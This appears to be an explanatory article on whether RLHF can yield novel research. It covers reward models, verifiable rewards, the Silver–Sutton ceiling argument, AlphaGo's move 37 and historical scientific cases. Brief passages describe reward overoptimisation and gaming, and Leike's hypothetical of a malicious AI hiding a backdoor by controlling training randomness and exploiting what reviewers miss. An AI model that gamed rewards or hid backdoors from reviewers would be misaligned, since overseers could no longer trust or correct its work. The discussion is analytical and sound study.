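# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback produce novel research?

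## How models are trained on human ratings, and what counts as a new research result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those choices. Training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF became a standard finishing step for chat assistants in the early 2020s. Whether it could also train a model to do original research is disputed, partly over what the raters see and how the training algorithm uses their choices.

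A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and it produces an answer by drawing one fragment after another. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the answers it might give. During training, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The hard part is finding the reward, because an explanation of inflation has no built-in score the way a game of chess does.

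### From comparisons to a reward

Learning the reward from people is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people have time to give, so the contractors saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and a model trained to predict their choices rated the rest. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to define a reward for by hand.

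Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Using RLHF for research rests on a similar hope, that a rater might recognise a good idea they couldn't have come up with. A backflip is easier to judge than a research idea, though, because it takes about a second and anyone can tell whether it happened.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to instructions in ordinary language. Its model, InstructGPT, was OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT and is the usual textbook example. In the first stage of training, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the base model,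 meaning the model before any training on rewards.

Then come the comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data pile up quickly. On these the researchers trained a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s:

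$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. The higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, and the two differ only in their units (a gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points). Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected}))$.

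The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so no score means "correct". The preference data don't show whether an answer is correct either. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

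The gap between two answers' scores reflects the share of raters who prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. This consequence is less obvious but matters more for research. If 95% of raters prefer a paragraph because it is slightly tidier, it scores about 3 points higher than its rival. If raters split evenly between a deep idea and a dull one, the gap is 0, even when those who chose the deep idea strongly preferred it.

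The choices are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, nearly as well as another contractor would. These figures come from everyday requests by OpenAI's customers. About 11% of the prompts were brainstorming, and the illustrative example asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Agreement on prompts like that is weak evidence about whether two physicists would agree on a research proposal, and in either case two raters can agree and both be wrong.

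Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The policy starts as a copy of the base model and answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D and y is an answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the base model: the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the price of drifting. Suppose the base model gives some answer once in a million tries and the policy has come to give it once in ten. The logarithm is then about 11.5, and with β at 0.1 each such answer costs 1.15 points of reward. Very roughly, an unusual answer has to outscore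 the usual ones by that much before it pays to produce it so often. (The exact optimum of this objective is the base model's own distribution, reweighted towards high scores.)

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Judged by human preference, the method worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

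*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. An answer's score therefore depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, and if all the rewards are equal, no answer is favoured.

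### Ratings before and after the fact

InstructGPT's contractors rated answers after reading them, without seeing what the answers led to. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this kind of rating prejudgement. They contrast it with a grounded reward, which depends on what happened when somebody acted on the output. In one of their examples, an expert who reads a cake recipe and calls it promising has prejudged it, while somebody who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty has supplied a grounded reward.

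Both signals in the example come from people. A chemist who likes the look of a proposed synthesis is prejudging it. If the same chemist reports next month that the synthesis gave a good yield, that feedback is grounded, because it is based on what happened. Silver and Sutton, both reinforcement learning researchers, argue that training on prejudgement limits what a model can discover. A finished research paper falls between the two cases, because a reviewer can examine the experiment's outcome but can't yet know whether anyone will use the result.

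Some grounded rewards, called verifiable rewards, can be computed by a program without a human rater. Lambert gives simple examples in *Lecture 5* of his course on RLHF. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if it answers 77. A model asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers earns its reward if the code passes a test, such as returning 55 for the tenth number. A program has nothing definite to check in an explanation of opportunity cost, so a human or a trained model has to judge its clarity and completeness.

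The training algorithms are the same for both kinds of reward, but developers often drop the KL penalty when rewards are verifiable. Lambert notes that they usually set its weight, β, to zero when training on short maths problems, because verifiable rewards are harder to overoptimise. Developers are now starting to use the penalty again for long tasks with many steps and tools, where it keeps training stable.

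In the example of the primes, the program compares the model's answer with one that somebody already had, so a correct answer is not a new result. Training on known answers may well build skills that a model later uses on open problems. But training with verifiable rewards can reward a discovery directly only if the program can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. A proof checker can do this because it accepts or rejects any formal proof it receives, and so can a simulator that measures the strength of a proposed material.

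### What makes a research result new

"Novel" has a weak sense in machine learning. The behaviours that Christiano and colleagues describe as novel lay outside the standard benchmark tasks, and the backflip was new only to the simulated robot. A novel research result, by contrast, must be new to the field, correct, and worth having.

Some results fail just one of these tests. A theorem from 1931 that a student independently rediscovers is correct and valuable, but not new. A claimed room-temperature superconductor that turns out not to superconduct was new and would have been extremely valuable, but the claim was wrong. The product of two random 50-digit numbers is almost certainly new, and any laptop can confirm that it is correct, but nobody has a use for it.

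Newness, correctness and worth each need a different check. Checking whether a result is new requires a literature search, because the result itself can't show whether a group in a neighbouring field published it ten years ago under another name. Checking whether it is correct requires a proof or an experiment, which can take anywhere from a moment of computer time for a formal proof to years for a clinical trial. Deciding whether it is worthwhile requires judgement, and often nobody can settle the question until other researchers have tried to build on the result, which may also take years. Scientists still have to guess a result's worth in advance when they choose what to work on, and they call skill at this guessing research taste.

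By comparison, a rater's choice carries little information. The rater picks A or B, and the reward model reduces the reasons to one number. A physicist who prefers proposal A may think it is more original, more likely to work, or more important if it does work, or may just find it better written. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Ouyang and colleagues also collected more detailed labels, including whether an answer made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. None of the labels covered whether an idea was new or worth pursuing, and there was little reason to ask about that for a customer assistant.

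A research version of RLHF could ask raters separately whether a result is new, correct and worthwhile. It could also give them a literature search or the outcome of the experiment. Raters who have the outcome no longer have to judge correctness in advance. Worth is harder to handle this way because it depends partly on what researchers later do with the result, while novelty and correctness are matters of fact that a rater can get right or wrong. So people are hardest to replace as judges of worth, and their early judgements of it are also the hardest to check.

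### Three things that "scale" can mean

Arguments about RLHF are often about whether it "scales", which can refer to collecting more ratings, finding better raters, or optimising harder against existing ratings. RLHF could scale in one of these senses but not in another.

The simulated robots of 2017 learned from as few as 700 comparisons, and InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. More ratings average out noise, but they don't remove an error that the raters share. Suppose, as a contrived example, that 60% of qualified raters prefer a familiar idea to a better but unfamiliar one. With eleven ratings, the better idea comes out ahead by luck about one time in four. With ten thousand, it almost never does, so the larger dataset is worse because it makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

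Fixing an error that raters share requires better raters, such as specialists instead of general contractors, people with more time per item, or people with an AI assistant to help with checking. These raters are expensive and scarce. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones for preference data, and reports that buyers have to book work on mathematical reasoning or coding weeks ahead.

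A developer can optimise the policy harder without collecting new ratings, by running more training steps or lowering β. The policy then moves closer to whatever the reward model scores highest. This improves the policy if those scores are accurate, but otherwise it trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Human ratings give the reward model the least guidance on the most unusual answers.

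### Human ratings in the training pipelines of 2026

By 2026 human ratings are one of several sources of reward, and in published training recipes they are often not the main one. NVIDIA documents its open models in unusual detail. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage of reinforcement learning for that model uses verifiable rewards in 21 training environments, covering maths, code, formal proofs, puzzles, safety, chat and tool use. In the next stage, on software engineering, the model is rewarded when its patch passes the project's tests. RLHF follows as a separate stage, and NVIDIA's stated aims for it are instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction, with no mention of finding good research ideas.

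RLHF and training on verifiable rewards are less separate than the order of the stages suggests. The reward model in NVIDIA's RLHF stage is a large language model that the company trained on human preference data and steers with written principles. The same model also supplied rewards during the first stage. Lambert writes that, more generally, a clean split between RLHF and verifiable rewards is useful for teaching but rare in practice. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor whose training again combines the two and then merges the skills of several specialist models into one. The smaller model, Lightning, gets supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards but no RLHF stage.

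The AI judge, a language model that rates answers, is an intermediate option between the human rater and the program. It usually works from a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. This extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the judge. The judge's standards need not come directly from people. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained to match the median scores of several frontier models, so any human judgement it contains is what those models had already learned.

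Experts also contribute by building tasks rather than rating answers. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained NVIDIA's model on five sets of such tasks, one set at a time. The tasks cover software engineering, complex constraints, long sequences of tool use, professional charts and business documents. Mehta and Chen report gains of between 4.5 and 13.8 percentage points on twelve benchmarks. The largest gain was on GDP.pdf, where the score rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. Both authors work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data and built four of the twelve benchmarks, so the figures call for some caution. The person who sets such a task generally knows what a good answer looks like, but nobody knows that for an open research question.

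It is hard to tell how far any of this describes the largest commercial models. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of the cost and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead, and that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

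## The view that human ratings put a ceiling on discovery

Several prominent researchers in reinforcement learning think a model trained on human ratings can't discover much that its raters wouldn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton gave the best-known statement of this view in 2025. It builds on Sutton's argument in a 2019 essay that the biggest leaps in AI came from systems that learn for themselves with a lot of computing power, not from human insight (summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

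### The argument from prejudgement

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. In RLHF, the reward comes from raters' prejudgement of an output.
2. Training makes an output more common only if it earns a higher reward than the alternatives.
3. Some strategies are better than the ones people favour, and raters underrate them.
4. Therefore, training on such ratings won't lead a model to those strategies.

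Silver and Sutton write that "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". They call the result "an impenetrable ceiling". One of their examples is an AI scientist that suggests experiments to an expert. If the expert turns down a good experiment, nobody runs it and the mistake goes unnoticed. Training on the low rating then makes the AI less likely to suggest similar experiments.

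Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A model trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on answers from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles to fit the results. Without that contact with the world, they write, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example is about copying experts' reasoning, but it also applies to ratings, because physicists in 1726 would have been unlikely to rate quantum mechanics highly.

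### Training AlphaGo on opinions

*RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024) is probably the most widely read statement of the view that human ratings limit discovery. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned partly from winning and losing. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines training it on people's opinions instead.

In Karpathy's thought experiment, people compare two board positions and pick the one they like better. After about 100,000 comparisons, the developers train a reward model to match the average choice, which he calls a "vibe check". They then train the program to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly. He predicts that this wouldn't have led "anywhere too interesting", for two reasons.

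People's impressions can be wrong, so the program would learn to reach positions that look good but don't always win. Karpathy thinks the other problem, overoptimisation, is much worse, because training would steer the program towards bad positions that the reward model happens to score very highly. He describes language models that start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" for the same reason. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but others turn up, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

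A better reward model would give fewer of these chance high scores, but even a perfect one would reproduce the mistakes that raters share. Those shared mistakes cause the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

Karpathy predicts the outcome but reports no experiment. He also doesn't specify how strong the raters are, and a top professional can judge a Go position far better than a beginner can. He grants that RLHF helps language models, because most people can pick out a good poem more easily than they can write one.

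### Move 37

The favourite example of what human opinion would have missed is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016. The move surprised the commentators. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), almost all of them said that no human would play it. VietNamNet's March 2026 retrospective, *Trí tuệ nhân tạo đã thông minh đến mức nào*, reports that professional commentators at first took it for a blunder. About 100 moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

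DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, in a post that Google published after the match. The number came from a neural network that DeepMind had trained to imitate strong players, using about 30 million of their moves on an online Go server, so it estimates how often such players would choose that move in that position. A program that only imitated them would almost never have played it.

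It would also have been a weak program. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, reports that the imitation network on its own won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. DeepMind then had the network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, a simple algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the network's parameters θ for every move a that it had made in a position s:

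$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; z\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad z=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{after a win}\\ -1 & \text{after a loss}\end{cases}$$

A win makes all the moves in the game more likely, and a loss makes them all less likely. This is crude, because a blunder in a won game also becomes more likely. But over a million games, good moves turn up in wins more often than bad ones do, so the errors largely average out. The resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, though nobody had told it which moves were good.

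AlphaGo chose move 37 with the help of a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on the results of another 30 million games that the improved network played against itself. During the match, AlphaGo searched ahead from the current position, using the imitation network to suggest moves and the value network, along with quick simulated games, to score the positions that followed. The imitation network, which had learned from human play, gave move 37 almost no weight, so AlphaGo must have chosen the move because of those scores.

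Suppose a reward model trained on people's choices had replaced the value network. If 80% of the raters had preferred the position after a more ordinary move, the reward model would have learned to score move 37 about 1.4 points lower than that move (by the Bradley-Terry formula). Winning the game wouldn't have changed that score, because in this set-up the reward model doesn't receive the game's result.

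The 80% figure is invented, and the real evidence about what raters would have done is weaker than the story suggests. The commentators were reacting live, without time to compare positions carefully. Lee, who had the most reason to study the move, later said it had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. This suggests that a top player can recognise such a move on seeing it, although Lee already knew the result when he said so. Humans can also find moves this rare. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, 1 in 10,000, and it led to his only win.

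In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) says AlphaGo's move 37 signalled that its techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Go suits these techniques unusually well, however, because the rules are exact, every game ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Karpathy similarly says that the reward in Go takes little computation and is impossible to game. A chemist can't run a research programme to completion millions of times to find out whether it was worthwhile.

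### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton gave a more general account of discovery in a 2026 talk, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He began with an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes much of generative AI's output. A model can copy something good or produce something new at random, but it can't identify which of its new ideas are good.

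According to Sutton, a system makes discoveries by producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and continuing to use what works (selective retention). He finds the same pattern in evolution, scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. Generative models already supply variation, so the main thing they lack is evaluation. Without it, a new idea may appear, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". His examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. Each can test what it produces. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning, AlphaProof formally checks its proofs and Claude Code runs its code.

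RLHF also has all three steps. The policy samples several answers, the reward model evaluates them, and the training update retains the preferred ones. Sutton allows that the evaluation can come from people, as when a user picks the best of several generated images. He criticizes models that produce outputs without evaluating them. His account therefore doesn't rule out discovery through human ratings, but it implies that the outcome depends on how good the evaluation is. If raters give a valuable new idea a low score, selective retention removes it.

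Sutton doesn't always distinguish imitation from feedback. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described large language models as "mimicking people, doing what people say you should do". These are different sources of error, because a model that mimics people learns to write what they would write, while a model trained on ratings can learn to write something that raters like but none of them would have written.

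### How far the ceiling extends

Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling. Later in the essay they drop the qualification and say that human-centred training leaves agents unable to "go beyond existing human knowledge". The stronger claim doesn't follow from their argument, which is about strategies that raters underrate. A strategy can be new to everyone without being underrated. A mathematician who reads a short, correct proof of an open conjecture will probably rate it highly, even though the proof wasn't part of existing human knowledge. So their argument limits discovery to what raters can recognise, which may be much more than they can produce.

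The ceiling can also be higher than a typical rater's judgement. If each rater prefers the better of two ideas 55% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority of 101 raters picks the better idea about 84% of the time. The argument for a ceiling depends on raters sharing errors, for example because their common training makes a certain kind of idea look wrong. The essay doesn't investigate the empirical questions of whether experts in a given field have such blind spots and how many good ideas fall into them.

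Chess offers a partial counterexample. IBM's Deep Blue judged positions with human-written rules of thumb about what makes a position good. It still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because it applied those rules to positions many moves ahead. Human judgement can thus support superhuman play if a program can work out the consequences of moves exactly and use judgement only to evaluate the resulting positions. In research, working out the consequences usually means doing the experiment.

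The argument also depends on when people judge an idea. Silver and Sutton accept human feedback when people report the consequences of an action, and they count such reports as grounded rewards. They compare this with a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though much of that experience is interaction with people. If developers trained a model on scientists' reports of how well a proposed method had worked, the proposal would no longer have to look good in advance. Somebody would still have to decide to try it, though, and if a lab tries only the proposals its experts like, their judgment will again limit what it can discover.

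### Measured signals, tuned by users

Silver and Sutton also need to explain who chooses what to measure. An agent that only maximises one number, such as a material's strength, isn't much use to somebody who also cares about price and weight. They sketch a solution with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from users adjusts how those signals combine into a reward. One way to write this is

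$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_w(\text{signals},\,\text{goal})\big]$$

Here r is a neural network with parameters w that turns the measurements and the user's stated goal into a single reward. The policy π learns to maximise that reward, and U is users' satisfaction with what the policy does. In one example, a user asks to get fitter, and the reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user says they are exhausted, the developers (or an automatic procedure) change w, perhaps to give sleep more weight.

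The proposal would work similarly for a research problem. Suppose a company wants a stronger alloy, and the reward starts out as tensile strength in a simulator. The agent finds a very strong alloy that is one-third iridium, one of the most expensive metals. The engineers complain, and cost is added to the reward. The simulator tests each recipe, so the engineers never have to judge whether an unfamiliar one looks plausible, and the agent can find recipes they would have dismissed. Silver and Sutton expect that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

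People still decide what counts as success at the upper level, so their blind spots can still limit what the agent finds. If the engineers see no use for an alloy that is weak but conducts heat unusually well, their feedback will steer the agent away from it. Grounding the feedback helps only if users respond after the consequences have appeared, which for a new drug can take years of trials. Silver and Sutton acknowledge such delays. They present the two-level scheme as one possible approach and report no tests of it. They also hope that user feedback would correct a badly chosen reward before it does much harm, but they say this isn't guaranteed.

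Signals measured in the world can also be poor guides to what people want. Silver and Sutton's list of such signals includes exam results, profits and likes. Teachers can raise exam results without teaching much, and a like is usually a snap judgement of the kind Karpathy calls a vibe check.

Karpathy has since come to doubt reinforcement learning in general, not just RLHF. In 2024 he hoped that whoever found objective rewards for open-ended problems could train language models with a real chance of beating people at them. Later, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He still rates reinforcement learning above imitating human answers and hasn't gone back to favouring human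 opinion. He expects the use of reinforcement learning to keep growing, and sees promise in environments where models act and see the results. But he thinks people learn by more powerful and efficient methods, which nobody has yet properly invented for machines.

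## The view that research judgement can be learned from people

Researchers who hope to train models on human judgement start from the observation that people can recognise many things they couldn't have made. They also argue that a developer can replace the rater with a check against the world only where such a check exists, and that in some famous cases it arrived decades or centuries after scientists had to decide which theory to work on.

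### Recognising what nobody could demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues gave a clear example when they taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Hopper is a single leg, so nobody can show it how to flip by doing one. The researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. A different simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from another 800 comparisons, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

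Nine hundred choices between two clips contain little more than a hundred bytes of information, about as much as a short text message, which is far too little to specify how hard to drive each joint at each moment. The learning algorithm worked that out by trial and error in the simulator, and the raters only told it which attempts looked better. Optimists hope research can work the same way, with people judging the attempts and the algorithm working out how to improve them.

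Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the backflip experiment, later turned this into a general principle. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, he proposed that AI systems do most of the research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) while people check the results. The plan saves effort only if "evaluation is easier than generation", which he thinks is true of most things. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

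Leike says that academic research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. He calls this incredibly high, but the conference rejects most submissions, so committees would often agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, and Leike limits his claim to writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

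He has a better argument, which applies to any field. If evaluating alignment research were as hard as doing it, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it from scratch. Scientists build on results they couldn't have found themselves, so they must be able to evaluate at least some of them.

### When checking is harder than making

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is much less optimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that he and Christiano mainly disagree about whether solutions are generally easy to check. If they are, he writes, people can delegate almost anything.

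Part of the intuition that checking is easy comes from computer science. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check, an example Jason Wei uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP problems, and most believe that some of these can't be solved quickly. Since NP includes only problems that are easy to check, this belief supports a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

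For problems outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Leike gives a more everyday example, which is that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is really yours.

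A defender of the principle can reply that the checker may reject work that is hard to check. Somebody who asks for a program that halts and gets a baffling one can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. The checker can also ask to see the working. It is very hard to confirm that the product of two huge primes has exactly two prime factors if you have only the product, but a computer can confirm it almost immediately if the sender includes the primes. In research, the checker can similarly ask for the proof, the code or the raw data.

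A rater can avoid being fooled by rejecting whatever they can't check, but this also rejects good theories whose decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. The rater's judgement then limits what the model can discover, as Silver and Sutton argue.

How well the principle holds for a task depends partly on how much the rater can see. A clip of a backflip shows everything that matters. But on the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback with the 2017 method never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect this is because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Leike's example of a bad market is nutritional supplements, which are often low in quality because buyers would need expensive lab equipment to test them. Research proposals are similarly hard to judge, because a flaw in a theory may be in an assumption that everyone shares or in a measurement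 that nobody has made.

How hard the work is to judge also depends on what the rater has to establish. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. Establishing that no bugs are left is much harder. Human review works partly because reviewers don't have to catch everything. Missing some errors is riskier if the system producing the work has learned what reviewers miss. Leike describes a hypothetical malicious AI that hides a backdoor in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code.

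Leike leaves open how much of the advantage remains when the evaluator can't try things out. If code might be dangerous to run, he thinks rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it. Someone rating a research proposal before anyone has done the experiment is in much the same position.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, is cautious about this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" (difficult tasks without clear criteria for success), although his team's work on supervising AI focused on them for a good part of 2025. He lists research taste among the things "we don't know how to evaluate reliably". He suggests training models on examples of good taste, or partly replacing taste with brute force by letting models try lots of things and filtering the findings. He also says his team spends very little of its research time on decisions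 based on taste, though a short decision can determine what the team does for the next six months.

### Theories that had no quick test

Even if experts are unreliable raters, rewarding the theory that best fits the observations can be a poor alternative. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits in 1543, his predictions were no better than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, which astronomers had been refining for fourteen centuries.

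Copernicus's model wasn't clearly simpler than Ptolemy's either. Ptolemy had used epicycles (small circles whose centres move along larger ones) and the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks uniform. Copernicus disliked the equant, but to remove it he had to add epicycles of his own.

Copernicus's model had advantages. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, and in his model this happens automatically when one planet overtakes another. The model also implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival model, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, explained both of these things too.

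An obvious way to tell the two apart was to look for parallax. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Aristarchus had proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC, and the lack of a visible shift already counted against him. The only defence was that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it, which was correct but must have sounded like an excuse. Friedrich Bessel finally measured a star's parallax in 1838. It was about a third of an arcsecond, roughly the width of a small coin seen from 13 kilometres away.

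A reward that depended on measuring stellar parallax would have come 295 years after Copernicus published his theory, when Bessel made the measurement. Most astronomers accepted that the Earth moves well before then. Kepler had replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, and in 1687 Newton explained the planets' orbits, the tides and falling objects with one theory of gravity. Astronomers could judge theories without the decisive test, but nobody has managed to write down how they did it as a set of rules. This is probably the best reason to try to learn that judgement from people.

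The same history shows how badly that judgement can go wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, which became known as Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 without any new planet.

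Before anyone had searched for them with a telescope, Neptune and Vulcan looked like equally sensible proposals. If anything, Vulcan looked better, because the same reasoning had just worked for Neptune. A reward model trained on astronomers' opinions in 1850 would have given the Vulcan proposal a high score.

New data can even count against a correct idea for decades. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine was an exception at 35.5, and more careful measurements, which gave 35.46, strengthened the evidence against him. Around a century later, scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been largely right, but a reward based on the best available measurements would have penalized his followers more as the instruments improved.

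Without a quick test of an idea, researchers have to rely on their judgement, even though it may be poor. Astronomy and chemistry coped without quick tests partly because stubborn people kept working on ideas that their colleagues had given up on. A single reward model trained on the average expert's judgement would tend to remove this kind of disagreement, unless its developers deliberately kept some of it.

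### Better predictions from the same ideas

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues more broadly against relying on predictive accuracy. Current AI is very good at predicting within an existing framework, but a major advance often means replacing the framework with a simpler one whose consequences nobody has explored. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with four equations. They implied waves that nobody had yet detected, which became the basis of radio. A system that only fitted the old measurements, however well, wouldn't have found those waves.

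William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London in the mid-nineteenth century and found more of them in low-lying districts, which he blamed on bad air collecting there. Those districts were also closer to the Thames, whose contaminated water was spreading the disease. A model trained on his records could have predicted which neighbourhoods were in danger, but because the records were organised around air, more computing power wouldn't have helped it identify water as the cause.

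Einstein's special theory of relativity is an example of a new framework that did not predict any better at first. Physicists used to think that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. When an experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction they move, by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's theory, published in 1905, did not need the ether. As Asimov Press points out, the two theories initially explained the data about equally well, so a reward for accuracy would have been about the same for both. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory before experiments around 1940 showed directly that fast-moving particles decay more slowly.

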